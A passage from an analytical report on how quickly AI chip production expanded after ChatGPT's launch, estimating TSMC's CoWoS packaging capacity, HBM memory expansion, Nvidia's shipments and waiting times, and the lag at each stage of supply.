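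By late September 2024 toolmakers were already building equipment for the site, for delivery from April 2025. The first tools were therefore due about eight months after the purchase. That is not much longer than the tools' own lead time, so converting the building added little delay. The same report put the Innolux factory's future capacity at nine times Zhunan's, which is hard to believe because its total floor area is only a little over twice the ground area of the Zhunan site.

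Comparing the three sites shows fairly clearly how much time a building adds. At Zhunan, TSMC could install tools as soon as they arrived. At the Innolux plant, it planned to wait about eight months, but it would have spent nearly all of that time waiting for tools anyway. At Chiayi, the wait was about 17 months, much of it for the building.

### How much capacity TSMC installed

Analysts measure CoWoS capacity in wafers per month. TSMC does not publish the figure, so every number in the table is an outside estimate.

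| Date | CoWoS wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2023 | about 8,000 | Tom's Hardware, from DIGITIMES |
| September 2023 | about 12,000 | TechNode, from the Economic Daily News |
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI, from industry reports |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI, from industry reports |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI, from industry reports |

The increase from 8,000 to 12,000 within about three months seems too fast to have come from new tools alone. The space freed at Longtan may have helped, but it is more likely that the two newspapers' sources counted capacity differently. Estimates of growth in the second half of 2023 therefore depend on the starting figure. Capacity grew by a factor of 1.6 to 2 by December if it was 8,000 in the middle of the year, but by a third at most in the last months of the year if it was already 12,000 in September.

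The growth in 2024 is much clearer. Capacity grew by a factor of 2.2 to 3.1 that year, so TSMC beat its July 2023 promise to double it. The top of that range is close to the tripling Wei had described by accident. In 2025 capacity grew by a further factor of 1.6 to 2.1.

Hardly anyone forecast this in the summer of 2023. The forecasts for 2024 rose with each new report of tool orders:

| When made | Forecast for 2024, wafers per month |
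|---|---|
| June to August 2023 | 14,500–16,600 |
| September 2023 | 25,000–30,000 |
| October 2023 | over 30,000 |
| During 2024 | 45,000–50,000 |
| September 2024 | over 32,000, or nearly 40,000 with outsourced capacity |
| *Later estimate for the end of 2024* | *35,000–40,000* |

The summer 2023 forecasts put capacity at less than half of what TSMC installed. They may have fairly reflected the tools TSMC had ordered by then, before it ordered more in September and October. A capacity forecast of this kind is mostly based on existing orders, so it goes out of date when the buyer orders more.

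Forecasts could also be too high. TweakTown's 2024 article *TSMC to expand advanced packaging capacity at 3 plants* gives industry estimates of 45,000 to 50,000 wafers a month by the end of that year, which TSMC did not reach. The article's forecast for 2025, 50,000 wafers a month, was at least 15,000 too low.

### Telling a forecast from an installed figure

Forecasts and estimates of installed capacity often appear side by side in the same units, and later writers drop the word "expected" when they copy the forecasts. The simplest way to tell them apart is to compare the publication date with the date the number describes. Epoch AI's table, for example, lists 90,000 to 110,000 wafers a month for the end of 2026 alongside its figures for 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI compiled the table long before the end of 2026, so that figure is a forecast. An article from September 2023 gives both an estimate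 of current capacity, 12,000, and a forecast of 25,000 to 30,000 after expansion.

Repeated reporting of a number is weak evidence that it is correct. Two Tom's Hardware articles report the increase from 8,000 to 11,000 and then to 14,500–16,600, but they use the same unofficial numbers. TechNode and TrendForce both took the September figures from the Economic Daily News.

Capacity figures also differ in which factories they cover. In September 2024, analysts expected TSMC's own lines to pass 32,000 wafers a month by the end of the year, and the total to approach 40,000 including work it sent to other firms. Whether outsourced work is included could explain much of the range in the later estimate.

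Claims that capacity will "double" also need care, because they may refer to capacity on the last day of the year or to everything produced during it. In October 2023 Wei said that capacity would double by the end of 2024 but that output would more than double from one year to the next. In January 2024 he told analysts that TSMC was doubling its output that year and that this was "still not enough" (Insider Monkey's *Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company Limited (NYSE:TSM) Q4 2023 Earnings Call Transcript*). If capacity rose steadily from 14,500 to 37,500, the midpoints of the year-end ranges, it averaged 26,000 over 2024. Multiplying the year-end figure by 12 would then overstate the year's potential output by over 40%.

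Capacity probably did not rise steadily, however. Epoch AI gets its quarterly estimates by drawing a straight line between the year-end figures. But the tools ordered in October 2023 were due in March and April 2024 and then needed installing and testing, so more of the growth probably came in the second half of 2024 than these estimates suggest. For the same reason, the estimates cannot be used to date the first output from the new lines.

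## How long high-bandwidth memory took to follow

The memory makers also had to expand, but they were in a worse position to do it than TSMC. A slump in PC and phone sales had pushed memory prices down, and the industry was losing money. SK hynix, the South Korean company that made over 95% of the HBM3 used in the H100, had its first profitable quarter since 2022 only in early 2024, according to Data Center Dynamics. The investment newsletter upcurious reports in *Which AI Bottleneck Matters Most Right Now?* that memory makers halted work on new fabs in 2023 because of their losses.

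One of the halted projects later became the main new source of HBM. In September 2022 SK hynix announced a plant, M15X, beside its M15 plant in Cheongju. The company planned to break ground that October, finish in early 2025 and spend 15 trillion won over five years, as Han reported in *SK Hynix to Establish M15X Factory in Cheongju Next Month*. Work began on time, but SK hynix suspended it in April 2023 because of the downturn, according to The Korea Times (2024). That same month, a customer phoned TSMC to ask for much more packaging capacity.

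SK hynix had planned M15X for flash memory, which stores data in phones and drives, and suspended construction when it could not sell flash at a profit. HBM is made from a different kind of chip, DRAM, the working memory of computers, and SK hynix could still add HBM capacity elsewhere.

### New lines in existing plants

A memory maker can produce more HBM by switching some wafers on its existing lines from ordinary memory, because the chips in an HBM stack also start out on DRAM wafers. It then needs extra tools to make the vertical connections through each chip, called through-silicon vias (TSVs), and to bond the chips into a stack, which ordinary memory doesn't need.

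SK hynix took this route in 2023, when it began adding HBM packaging lines at M15, a flash memory plant, according to the Korean business news site KED Global. The DRAM came mainly from its other campus, in Icheon. TrendForce reported that SK hynix had installed TSV equipment at M15 by late 2024.

The memory makers' tool orders are harder to date than TSMC's. SK hynix was already adding lines in 2023, so it must have ordered the first tools that year or earlier. By the middle of 2023, its two rivals had also decided to expand. Patel and colleagues wrote in early July that Samsung was investing heavily to catch up and expected to ship HBM3 in the second half of the year. Micron, the American memory maker, had told investors that it would produce a newer version, HBM3E, in volume from the first quarter of 2024. Patel and colleagues found this hard to believe, because Micron was still struggling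 to make the best grade of HBM2E, two versions earlier.

SK hynix and Micron would have made some of this investment without ChatGPT. SK hynix had started making HBM3 in June 2022, and Micron had turned to HBM in 2018, after backing a competing technology. So the companies had committed to more HBM by mid-2023 at the latest, and they may have made some of those commitments before the demand shock.

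Conversion is quick because the building and most of the machines already exist, but it reduces the output of other memory. SK hynix said in April 2024 that HBM needs at least twice as much production capacity as the same amount of ordinary DRAM. By 2026 upcurious put the ratio at about three, rising toward four for the next version, HBM4. If a company moves a share *f* of its DRAM capacity to HBM, and HBM needs *r* times as much capacity per gigabyte, then

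total memory output = 1 − *f* + *f* ÷ *r*

as a fraction of what it was before. With *r* = 3, moving 10% of capacity cuts ordinary memory by 10% and adds HBM equal to only 3.3% of the old total. In 2023 this trade was cheap, because the ordinary memory was selling badly. It becomes expensive when customers want both.

### M15X, from decision to first output

On 24 April 2024, SK hynix's board approved 5.3 trillion won, about $3.9 billion, to finish the M15X building and use it for DRAM instead of flash. The company expected to spend more than 20 trillion won there in the long term, including equipment. The approval came almost 17 months after ChatGPT's launch and a year after SK hynix had stopped work on the site.

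| Date | M15X |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Construction begins |
| April 2023 | SK hynix suspends construction |
| 24 April 2024 | Board approves the plant for DRAM; work restarts within days |
| October 2025 | First cleanroom open, first tools moving in |
| February 2026 | First wafers enter the line (plan) |
| March 2026 | Second cleanroom open, about two months early |
| April 2026 | Early production reportedly increasing |
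| End of 2026 | Full capacity (plan) |

The October 2025 entry comes from The Asia Business Daily's *SK Hynix "M15X Opens Ahead of Schedule"* (2025), which reported on SK hynix's October 29 earnings call. A month earlier, TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Launches M15 Pilot Line for 1b DRAM Production* (2025) had described a pilot line starting up at M15X. If the first tools were only arriving in October, that line is very unlikely to have been processing wafers in September.

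Reuters' *SK Hynix speeds up new chip fab opening to meet memory demand* (2026) reports the plan to start processing wafers in February. Wang's *SK Hynix reportedly advances M15X ramp, opens second cleanroom ahead of schedule* and Hsiao's *SK Hynix M15X reportedly ramps early production*, both in DIGITIMES, cover the following months. In October 2026, SK hynix still expected to bring the plant to full capacity by the end of the year (Nam, *SK hynix logs record Q3 operating profit of $62.8 bil*, 2026).

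Chip fabrication takes 12 weeks on average, according to ECIA, so wafers started in February would have come out in May at the earliest. SK hynix then had to stack and test the chips. M15X therefore probably produced its first HBM between May and July 2026, 24 to 27 months after the board's decision. That is slightly ahead of the original schedule, which had volume production starting in the third quarter of 2026, according to DIGITIMES (2024).

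Those 24 to 27 months understate the time a new plant needs, because SK hynix had already worked on the site for six months before the suspension. On its October 2025 call, the company spoke of "two years of construction", which matches the 18 months since the restart plus those first six. Including the first six months but not the suspension, M15X took about 30 to 33 months from groundbreaking to first HBM.

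SK hynix's next plant is on a similar schedule. In April 2024 the company planned to start building its first fab in Yongin, south of Seoul, in March 2025 and finish it in May 2027. It has since moved the opening up to February 2027 and expects to ship the first production wafers in the fourth quarter of that year, according to 이 (2026), in *골조 끝낸 SK하이닉스 용인 1기 팹, 내년 4분기 첫 양산…'트리니티팹'도 베일 벗었다*. If construction started on schedule, those wafers would ship 31 to 33 months after it began. That includes about eight to ten months after the cleanroom opens, compared with six to nine at M15X.

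Tool deliveries add little to this total, because a company can order tools during construction. TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Starts Yongin Y1 Equipment Orders* (2026) reports that SK hynix had begun ordering tools for Yongin by July 2026, for installation mainly in March and April 2027. The tools will arrive soon after the cleanroom is ready.

### Micron's new sites

Micron was also short of cleanrooms, and its new ones come later still. Upcurious lists the dates the company has announced:

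| Site | What it adds | Announced date |
|---|---|---|
| Idaho | DRAM | First wafers in mid-2027 |
| Singapore | HBM packaging | Meaningful contribution in 2027 |
| Tongluo, Taiwan | DRAM | Meaningful shipments in fiscal 2028, which begins around September 2027 |

Micron bought the Tongluo plant from the Taiwanese chipmaker PSMC for about $2 billion. The building already had a cleanroom for 300 mm wafers, which saves Micron more than a year over building from scratch, according to a Korean report cited by TrendForce. TSMC saved time the same way by buying the Innolux factory in Tainan. Even so, Micron will not get much memory out of Tongluo until almost five years after ChatGPT's launch.

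These are all forecasts, and they are weak evidence of how fast Micron reacted, because it may have decided on some of these projects well after 2023. SK hynix's HBM packaging plant in Indiana is a clearer example of a slow response. The company announced the $3.87 billion plant in April 2024 and expects mass production there in the second half of 2028, more than four years later.

### Samsung and the wait for Nvidia's approval

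Nvidia strictly tests each new HBM product before mounting the stacks beside its processors, because one bad stack can ruin the whole package. Until its product passes, a memory maker can have a finished plant, working tools and a full line of wafers and still supply nothing to Nvidia, its most important customer.

If a product fails, the supplier has to find the fault, change the design or the process, and make new samples. Changing the DRAM chips themselves requires new wafers, which take about three months to make before stacking can begin. Two or three failed attempts can therefore take most of a year, and adding more tools doesn't shorten that time.

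Samsung was the world's largest memory maker and had the money to expand. By July 2023 it had shown a 12-layer HBM stack and was offering some accelerator companies favorable deals to win market share. But Nvidia reportedly did not approve Samsung's 12-layer HBM3E until September 2025. Six months earlier, SK hynix had already shipped samples of 12-layer HBM4, the next generation, to major customers, according to TrendForce.

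Samsung could still sell HBM to other companies, so its lines were not necessarily idle, but they added no 12-layer HBM3E to Nvidia's supply until Nvidia approved it. In the formula for accelerator output, M should therefore include only the stacks that the chip's designer has approved. Adding up the HBM capacity of all three makers will overestimate how many Nvidia chips it can support.

Each generation of HBM needs a new approval, which can change the order of the suppliers. Samsung (2026) announced on 12 February 2026 that it had begun mass production of HBM4 and shipped the industry's first commercial HBM4. The Asia Business Daily, in *Samsung formalizes first mass production and shipment of HBM4* (2026), took this to mean that the product had passed Nvidia's tests. SK hynix reportedly began volume shipments of its 12-layer HBM4 to Nvidia at the end of June (Wang, 2026, *SK Hynix reportedly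 starts Nvidia HBM4 shipments ahead of September ramp*).

SK hynix took 15 months to go from HBM4 samples to volume shipments. That time included testing, but also Nvidia's work to finish the chip that uses the memory. It was still far longer than the three to six months it took to install and qualify a packaging line, even though SK hynix was the most experienced supplier.

### How fast the market grew

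Epoch AI estimates how much all HBM suppliers together sold in each quarter:

| Quarter | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| January–March | $2.5 billion | $6.5 billion |
| April–June | $3.5 billion | $7.9 billion |
| July–September | $4.9 billion | $9.5 billion |
| October–December | $7.5 billion | $11.2 billion |

HBM sales tripled during 2024 and then grew by about half from the end of 2024 to the end of 2025. Epoch AI estimates total sales by dividing each supplier's HBM revenue by an outside estimate of its market share. It is more confident in the annual totals, about $18 billion for 2024 and $35 billion for 2025, than in any one quarter. The estimates dip in early 2025, and the dip is probably real, since there were reports at the time that HBM shipments had fallen.

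Revenue is a poor measure of HBM capacity because it also rises with price. Newer generations of HBM generally cost more per gigabyte, and a shortage can raise the price of the same product. But higher prices alone are very unlikely to explain the revenue growth in 2024. Even if the average price per gigabyte had risen by half, a tripling of revenue would still mean that volume had doubled.

The same assumption would be unsafe in 2026. In one quarter early that year, Micron's DRAM prices rose by around 65% while the number of bits it shipped rose by only about 5%, according to upcurious. Together, these changes raise revenue by over 70%, nearly all of it from price. Estimating capacity from 2026 revenue would therefore greatly overstate its growth.

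Wafer figures avoid the problem of price, but they count DRAM wafers, which SK hynix can use for HBM or for ordinary memory. The figures for its M15X plant also differ. TrendForce reported in March 2025 that SK hynix would be able to process 178,000 wafers a month of its 1b generation of DRAM by the end of that year, and 240,000 once M15X was fully running at the end of 2026. The difference of 62,000 fits the same report's statement that SK hynix might nearly double M15X's capacity from the planned 32,000. But KED Global had put the plant's eventual capacity at 100,000 wafers a month in April 2024, and TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly to Double DRAM Capacity in 2H26 to Match Samsung* (2025) put the first line's capacity at only about 10,000.

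### The memory lag in months

In Epoch AI's estimates, the first clear increase in HBM sales was 40%, in the second quarter of 2024. This was 16 to 19 months after ChatGPT's launch and roughly 13 to 15 months after Nvidia's first enlarged order. The estimates begin only in January 2024, so the first new production lines may have started earlier. HBM output must also have risen in 2023, because Nvidia was shipping more H100s, but some of that increase came from spare capacity.

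| Route | First extra HBM | After the decision | After ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|---|
| New lines in existing plants | April–June 2024, possibly earlier | 9 months or more | 16–19 months |
| New cleanroom (M15X) | May–July 2026 | 24–27 months | 41–44 months |

The nine months in the top row run from the start of July 2023. All three companies had plans to expand by then, so the real interval is probably longer. The two routes differ by about two years. Construction accounts for more than half of that gap, and SK hynix's wait until April 2024 to approve it accounts for most of the rest.

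### Whether memory or packaging held output back

Packaging was the bottleneck in AI chip supply in 2023. That July, Patel and colleagues called CoWoS the real bottleneck and described HBM supply as limited but growing. HBM was nearly as constrained, since neither had any spare capacity left. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* says that processor wafers, packaging and HBM have all been in short supply since 2023. The claim about wafers is hard to reconcile with TSMC's underused lines that year.

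Packaging probably still limited AI chip supply more than HBM did in 2024. In the last quarter of that year, the four largest AI chip designers used nearly all of the CoWoS supply, while about 38% of HBM went to other uses. Epoch AI links this to reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling HBM before new US export controls. Nvidia could not have used the stockpiled memory if it was an older type or came from a supplier it had not approved, so the percentages are weaker evidence than they appear. SK hynix had also sold all of its 2025 HBM output before the end of 2024, so the newest memory was clearly scarce.

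The limit seems to have moved to memory during 2025, as the four designers' share of packaging fell and their share of HBM rose to 97%. But that 97% includes HBM that Nvidia had bought and not yet put into chips. Nvidia held $3.8 billion of raw materials in January 2026. Epoch AI attributes 70% to 80% of Nvidia's inventory to AI chips, and assumes that these raw materials were mostly HBM and that Nvidia had bought 70% of them in the fourth quarter. On these figures, Nvidia bought about $2 billion of HBM that quarter that it had not yet used, or nearly a fifth of the quarter's supply. Without that unused HBM, the designers' share would be about 80%, slightly below their share of packaging.

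A stock of unused memory could mean that Nvidia was buying early because it expected a shortage, or that memory was arriving faster than TSMC could package it. The first explanation is more likely because new packaging lines had opened during the year and M15X had not yet produced anything. In October 2026 SK hynix was also forecasting a memory shortage through 2030, which suggests that the slack of 2023 was gone. Memory was probably the main limit by the end of 2025, though this is less certain than that packaging was the main limit in 2023.

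## Measuring output and choosing the end date

The phrase "capacity came online" can refer to at least four different events, and the first and last of them are more than three years apart:

| Possible end date | When it happened | Months after ChatGPT's launch |
|---|---|---|
| Shipments first rise clearly | May–July 2023 | 5–8 |
| First shipments that needed new packaging lines | January–June 2024 | 13–19 |
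| Buyers' waiting times fall | By February 2024 | about 15 |
| The shortage ends | Not by November 2026 | more than 47 |

The capacity lag ends with the second event, because the first rise in shipments came from slack. Waiting times depend on the number of orders as well as output. The shortage may never end, however fast the factories expand, because its end also depends on how fast demand grows.

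### Nvidia's revenue by quarter

Revenue is the best-documented sign of output.

| Quarter ending | Data center revenue, $ billion | Change from the quarter before |
|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | 3.62 | −6% |
| April 2023 | 4.28 | +18% |
| July 2023 | 10.32 | +141% |
| October 2023 | 14.51 | +41% |
| January 2024 | 18.4 | +27% |
| April 2024 | 22.6 | +23% |
| July 2024 | 26.3 | +16% |
| October 2024 and January 2025 | 33.2 on average | – |
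| April and July 2025 | 40.1 on average | – |
| October 2025 | 51.2 | – |
| October 2026 | 107.6 | – |

Nvidia (2023) announced the July 2023 figure that August, and the company reported another record the following quarter. The January 2024 figure was calculated from the growth rate Nvidia (2024) gave that May, and the two averages were calculated from annual totals compiled by Epoch AI. In its latest results, Nvidia reported that data center revenue had grown 110% in a year. Its total revenue rose 20% in that quarter alone.

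Revenue is an imperfect measure of output because the product changed. Epoch AI assumes that an A100 sold for $10,000 to $15,000 in 2023 and an H100 for $27,000 to $35,000. Nvidia could therefore more than double its revenue from a customer who switched from A100s to H100s, without selling that customer more chips.

### Counting chips and counting computing power

Nvidia does not publish the number of chips it sells each quarter, so Epoch AI estimates it from Nvidia's reported revenue from computing products. Epoch AI splits that revenue among chip models using what executives said on earnings calls, then divides each model's share by an estimated price.

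Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* also converts the counts into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's maximum rate of 8-bit operations, a common type of calculation in AI, by the H100's. An A100 counts as 0.32 of an H100, and a B200, from the later Blackwell generation, counts as 2.5. The H20, which Nvidia slowed down to sell legally in China, counts as 0.15.

Adding up the estimates for each model in Epoch AI's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* gives these totals for Nvidia:

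| Calendar quarter | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| April–June 2022 | 226,000 | 71,000 |
| October–December 2022 | 174,000 | 77,000 |
| January–March 2023 | 152,000 | 92,000 |
| April–June 2023 | 274,000 | 212,000 |
| July–September 2023 | 400,000 | 343,000 |
| October–December 2023 | 466,000 | 450,000 |
| January–March 2024 | 690,000 | 571,000 |
| April–June 2024 | 873,000 | 682,000 |
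| July–September 2024 | 1,066,000 | 832,000 |
| October–December 2024 | 1,208,000 | 1,238,000 |
| July–September 2025 | 1,032,000 | 2,373,000 |

From the last quarter of 2022 to the last quarter of 2023, the computing power Nvidia shipped grew 5.8-fold, but the number of chips grew only 2.7-fold. The rest of the growth came from replacing A100s with H100s, which raised computing power without requiring more chips to be packaged.

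The gap between the two measures later widened further. In the third quarter of 2025, Nvidia shipped slightly fewer chips than a year earlier but nearly three times the computing power. Neither figure is a good measure of factory capacity, because a Blackwell package holds two processor dies and a Hopper package (the H100's generation) holds one. Nvidia shipped about 1.8 times as many dies as a year earlier, which is within the range of estimates for the growth of TSMC's packaging capacity in 2025.

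Other designers' chips show the same effect. *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* (You) reports that shipments of Google's TPU chips by its partner Broadcom rose by about 65% between the second and third quarters of 2026, while the total computing power of those shipments doubled.

Across all the large designers, the computing power added each quarter grew by a factor of roughly 6 a year in 2023 and has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024, which means doubling every nine months (Juniewicz and You, 2026, *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*). Epoch AI had earlier estimated a doubling every seven months, or a factor of 3.3 a year (90% confidence interval 2.7 to 4.1), by fitting one constant growth rate to all the quarters since 2022. That rate averaged the surge of 2023 with the slower growth that followed.

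Epoch AI sees some evidence that growth has slowed further since 2024, but the change is not statistically significant. It may reflect only a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips, Rubin, which had brought in no revenue by July 2026.

### How accurate the chip counts are

In most of Epoch AI's 90% intervals, the upper bound is about twice the lower bound, and the intervals for Nvidia are narrower. The Nvidia estimates can also be checked against figures from Jensen Huang, who said in late 2025 that the company had sold 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million Blackwell chips outside China. Epoch AI's model gives 4.3 million Hopper chips, which is about 8% too high, and 2.54 million Blackwell chips, which is about 15% too low.

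The 2023 counts are uncertain because the average price of an H100 during the shortage isn't known precisely. In May 2023, SemiAnalysis estimated that an H100 sold as part of an eight-chip server cost about $24,000. Epoch AI uses an average of about $30,700 for 2023. If the lower price was typical, Nvidia sold over a quarter more H100s than the table shows.

The timing is imprecise too. Epoch AI converts Nvidia's fiscal quarters to calendar quarters by assuming that sales were constant within each fiscal quarter, which spreads a sudden jump over a longer period. The data also count chips at delivery, but some waited weeks or months before a data center switched them on.

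### The jump of May to July 2023

Nvidia's data center revenue rose by $6 billion in the quarter covered by its $11.0 billion forecast. New packaging tools cannot explain this increase, because even a chip sold at the end of July had entered packaging around the start of June, too soon for tools ordered in April to be running.

Little of the jump came from selling existing inventory. Nvidia's inventory fell by $0.29 billion that quarter, which was only about 7% of the roughly $4 billion cost of the goods it sold. In the previous quarter, the share was over a fifth.

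The supply Nvidia received nearly doubled that quarter. The chips could arrive so soon because TSMC already had nearly finished wafers in its die bank. These needed only about two months of packaging and later steps, so chips ordered in mid-March, when Nvidia probably placed its first enlarged order, could be sold in May. A wafer started in mid-March would not have become a finished H100 until about mid-August.

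Those dies still had to be packaged, and Epoch AI's estimates roughly indicate how much extra packaging they needed. Without Epoch's conversion to calendar quarters, the estimates are about 150,000 Nvidia chips for February to April 2023 and 335,000 for May to July. Nvidia had shipped 220,000 to 230,000 a quarter for most of 2022, so about two-fifths of the increase only brought it back to its 2022 volume, on lines that TSMC already had. The other 105,000 or so chips needed packaging capacity beyond what Nvidia had used in 2022. TSMC most likely provided it by running its lines closer to full capacity and giving Nvidia some of the capacity used by customers whose sales were weak.

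Higher prices were a smaller cause of the revenue growth. The evidence for this comes from Nvidia's costs, because Epoch AI calculates its chip counts from assumed prices, so they can't be used to test it. If Nvidia had only charged more for the same chips, its cost of revenue would have stayed flat. Instead it rose by about 60%, while total revenue rose by 88%, so revenue per dollar of cost grew by a little under a fifth. Much of that increase probably came from the change in product mix, since the H100 and its Chinese version, the H800, went from about half of Nvidia's AI chips to about 70%.

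Over a longer period, price and product mix mattered more. From the quarter ending in April 2023 to the one ending in April 2024, Nvidia's revenue grew by a factor of 3.6 and its cost of revenue by a factor of 2.2. Using revenue to measure output over that year would have considerably overestimated its growth.

### How much new lines added in 2023

The highest reported growth in packaging capacity gives a rough ceiling. This assumes that TSMC had capacity for 8,000 CoWoS wafers a month in the middle of 2023, 12,000 in September and 14,500 in December, that all of the increase came from new lines, and that Nvidia got the same share of new lines as of old ones. It also assumes, as Epoch AI does, that two-thirds of the packaging behind each quarter's sales was done in the previous quarter.

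New lines would then have packaged about 7% of the Nvidia chips sold in the third quarter and 27% of those sold in the fourth, or about 150,000 chips in all. Nvidia sold about 600,000 more chips in 2023 than it would have at its late-2022 rate. New lines therefore account for at most about a quarter of these extra chips, and under a fifth of the extra computing power.

If capacity was already 12,000 in the middle of the year, the same calculation gives only 2% or 3% of the extra chips. That seems too low, because the existing lines would have had to package about twice as many Nvidia chips in late 2023 as in mid-2022. Epoch AI estimates that Google's TPU shipments also rose, from 168,000 in the first quarter of 2023 to 403,000 in the fourth. Most of those TPUs were a much less powerful chip that probably needed less packaging, but they still used some of TSMC's packaging capacity.

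The true share is probably closer to a quarter, unless Nvidia got an unusually large part of the new lines. Even so, slack supplied most of the growth in 2023. Any new lines working by September added capacity, but not in response to ChatGPT, because TSMC must have ordered their tools before it decided to expand for AI, or moved them from other products.

### The first shipments from new lines

The lines TSMC ordered in response to AI demand began to add significantly to output in early 2024. Epoch AI estimates that growth in Nvidia's chip shipments slowed from 80% in the second quarter of 2023 to 46% in the third and 17% in the fourth, then rose to 48% in the first quarter of 2024. Growth would follow this pattern if spare capacity ran out and new lines then supplied further increases.

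The pattern is only suggestive. In October 2023 the US government banned exports of the chips Nvidia had been selling to China, which reduced sales in the fourth quarter, and the H20 replaced them from February 2024. Excluding the H20, Nvidia's chip shipments grew only 18% in the first quarter of 2024. But each H20 also needs packaging, so the total number of packages still rose sharply.

The tool deliveries suggest a similar date. Toolmakers had shipped nearly 20 machines by 12 October 2023. If installation and testing took three to six months, and packaging to sale took another two, chips from those machines would have reached buyers between about March and June 2024. Some machines arrived before October, so the first chips could have reached buyers as early as January. January to June 2024 gives the range of 13 to 19 months after ChatGPT's launch.

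### Waiting times for the H100

In July 2023 the H100 was sold out until early 2024, so a new buyer faced a wait of roughly six months or more. UBS analysts estimated in February 2024 that the wait had fallen from 8 to 11 months to 3 or 4. Buyers had begun to get chips sooner, before most of the new packaging lines could have delivered anything.

A wait can shorten because supply rises or because orders disappear. During a shortage, buyers often place the same order with several sellers, or ask for more than they need in the hope of getting enough, and then cancel the excess when chips become available. The length of the wait is roughly

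waiting time = unfilled orders ÷ monthly shipments.

This makes it possible to estimate how much of the fall in the wait came from higher supply. Epoch AI estimates that shipments of the H100 and its successor, the H200, averaged about 87,000 a month in the third quarter of 2023, 141,000 in the fourth and 184,000 in the first quarter of 2024. If the wait was 9.5 months at the third-quarter rate, the same unfilled orders would have taken 4.5 months to fill at the first-quarter rate. Higher supply would then explain over four-fifths of the fall to 3.5 months. If the wait was still 9.5 months at the fourth-quarter rate, higher supply would have cut it only to 7.3 months, which would explain a little over a third of the fall.

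A shorter queue must explain the rest of the drop. Customers may have canceled duplicate orders, but the queue could also have shortened because buyers waited for a newer chip or because for a time Nvidia delivered more than customers ordered.

Double-ordering was probably not the main cause. If it had been, Nvidia's sales should have stalled once the duplicate orders disappeared, and unsold chips should have piled up. Instead, shipments of the H100 and H200 rose to about 791,000 in the third quarter of 2024, nearly twice as many as in the last quarter of 2023. Nvidia's inventory grew by about a quarter between January and July 2024, more slowly than its data center revenue. Nvidia reported that this revenue grew 154% over the year to July 2024.

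In a September 2024 Financial Times report cited by Epoch AI, SemiAnalysis said that Nvidia had recently cut prices and was selling H100s for $20,000 to $23,000. By then the H200 was on sale and Blackwell was close to release, so the cut is weak evidence about total supply.

### The Blackwell delay

Nvidia said in May 2024 that Blackwell was in full production, but the first B200 shipments in Epoch AI's data are from the last quarter of that year. In between, Nvidia found a design flaw that lowered the share of working chips, and in August it said it had changed one of the masks used to print the chip. This delay was specific to Blackwell, so it should not be added to the capacity lag.

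TSMC's packaging lines had other chips to package in the meantime. Shipments of the H100 and H200 rose 22% in the third quarter of 2024, and H20 shipments rose by a similar percentage. If the flaw had left many packaging lines idle, total shipments should have stalled.

The delay distorts growth measured in H100-equivalents. From the third to the fourth quarter of 2024, Nvidia's chip shipments rose 13% while the computing power it shipped rose 49%, mostly because the shipments included 201,000 B200s. Someone looking only at computing power might conclude that many new production lines had just opened.

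### TSMC's forecasts of when the shortage would end

TSMC's managers first expected the company's expansion to relieve the shortage in 18 months. Mark Liu gave that estimate to the Japanese newspaper Nikkei in September 2023 and said TSMC was meeting about 80% of its customers' needs (Shilov, 2023, *TSMC*).

| Date | What TSMC said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Wei expected some relief in 2024, probably toward the end | Demand still exceeded supply in October 2024 |
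| September 2023 | Liu expected relief in 18 months, or about March 2025 | The four largest AI chip designers took 99% of CoWoS supply in early 2025 |
| January 2024 | Wei said doubling output that year was not enough | Demand exceeded supply all year |
| October 2024 | Demand would exceed supply even after doubling again in 2025 | Packaging eased somewhat from spring 2025, as memory became scarcer |
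| July 2026 | Wei called CoWoS capacity "extremely tight" | – |

The October 2024 forecast comes from *TSMC CoWoS Capacity Doubles for Two Years, Still Insufficient* (btarunr), and the July 2026 statement comes from *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion* (Wang, 2026).

Liu's forecast was more wrong about demand than about construction. If TSMC was meeting 80% of its customers' needs, it needed 25% more capacity to meet them all. That meant going from about 12,000 wafers a month to 15,000, and estimates of its capacity at the end of 2023 range from 13,000 to 16,000. If demand had stopped growing in September 2023, TSMC could therefore have met it by early 2024, a year before Liu's date. The gap may have been larger, because his 80% may have included orders for later delivery, but capacity roughly tripled between September 2023 and the end of 2024.

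Customers kept asking for more, and by October 2024 TSMC had already ordered tools for 2026. Toolmakers' delivery slots for 2025 were nearly full. Supply-chain sources, who had expected capacity of 100,000 to 120,000 wafers a month in 2026, now thought it could reach 140,000 to 150,000.

Supply has kept growing quickly since then. Epoch AI separately estimated that the industry installed 2.7 times as much new computing power in 2025 as in 2024. But *Is a compute crunch coming?* (Sevilla, 2026) found that demand for tokens, the pieces of text that AI models read and write, appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to process them. In November 2026, Epoch AI still said that demand for AI chips exceeded supply.

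## Adding up the stages without double counting

The dates above give a rough length for each stage between ChatGPT's launch and the first chips from new packaging lines. Public sources do not separate installation from qualification, or production from shipping, so each pair shares a row in the table. The last two rows cover work done alongside the other stages. All figures are in months.

| Stage | Low | Middle | High | Confidence |
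|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice: launch to Nvidia's first enlarged order | 2 | 3.5 | 5 | Medium; Nvidia's accounts show only the quarter |
| Order: Nvidia's order to TSMC's first tool order | 0 | 1 | 3 | Low; both dates are uncertain |
| Deliver: tool order to arrival | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | Medium; reported waits fit known shipments |
| Install and qualify | 3 | 4.5 | 6 | Low; based on plans and press reports |
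| Produce and ship: start of packaging to sale | 1.5 | 2 | 2.5 | Medium; a general industry figure |
| *Alongside:* make, test and cut the dies | 3 | 3.5 | 6 | Low; a general industry figure |
| *Alongside:* deliver and test new memory tools | 9 | 10.5 | 12 | Low; one forecast from 2023 |

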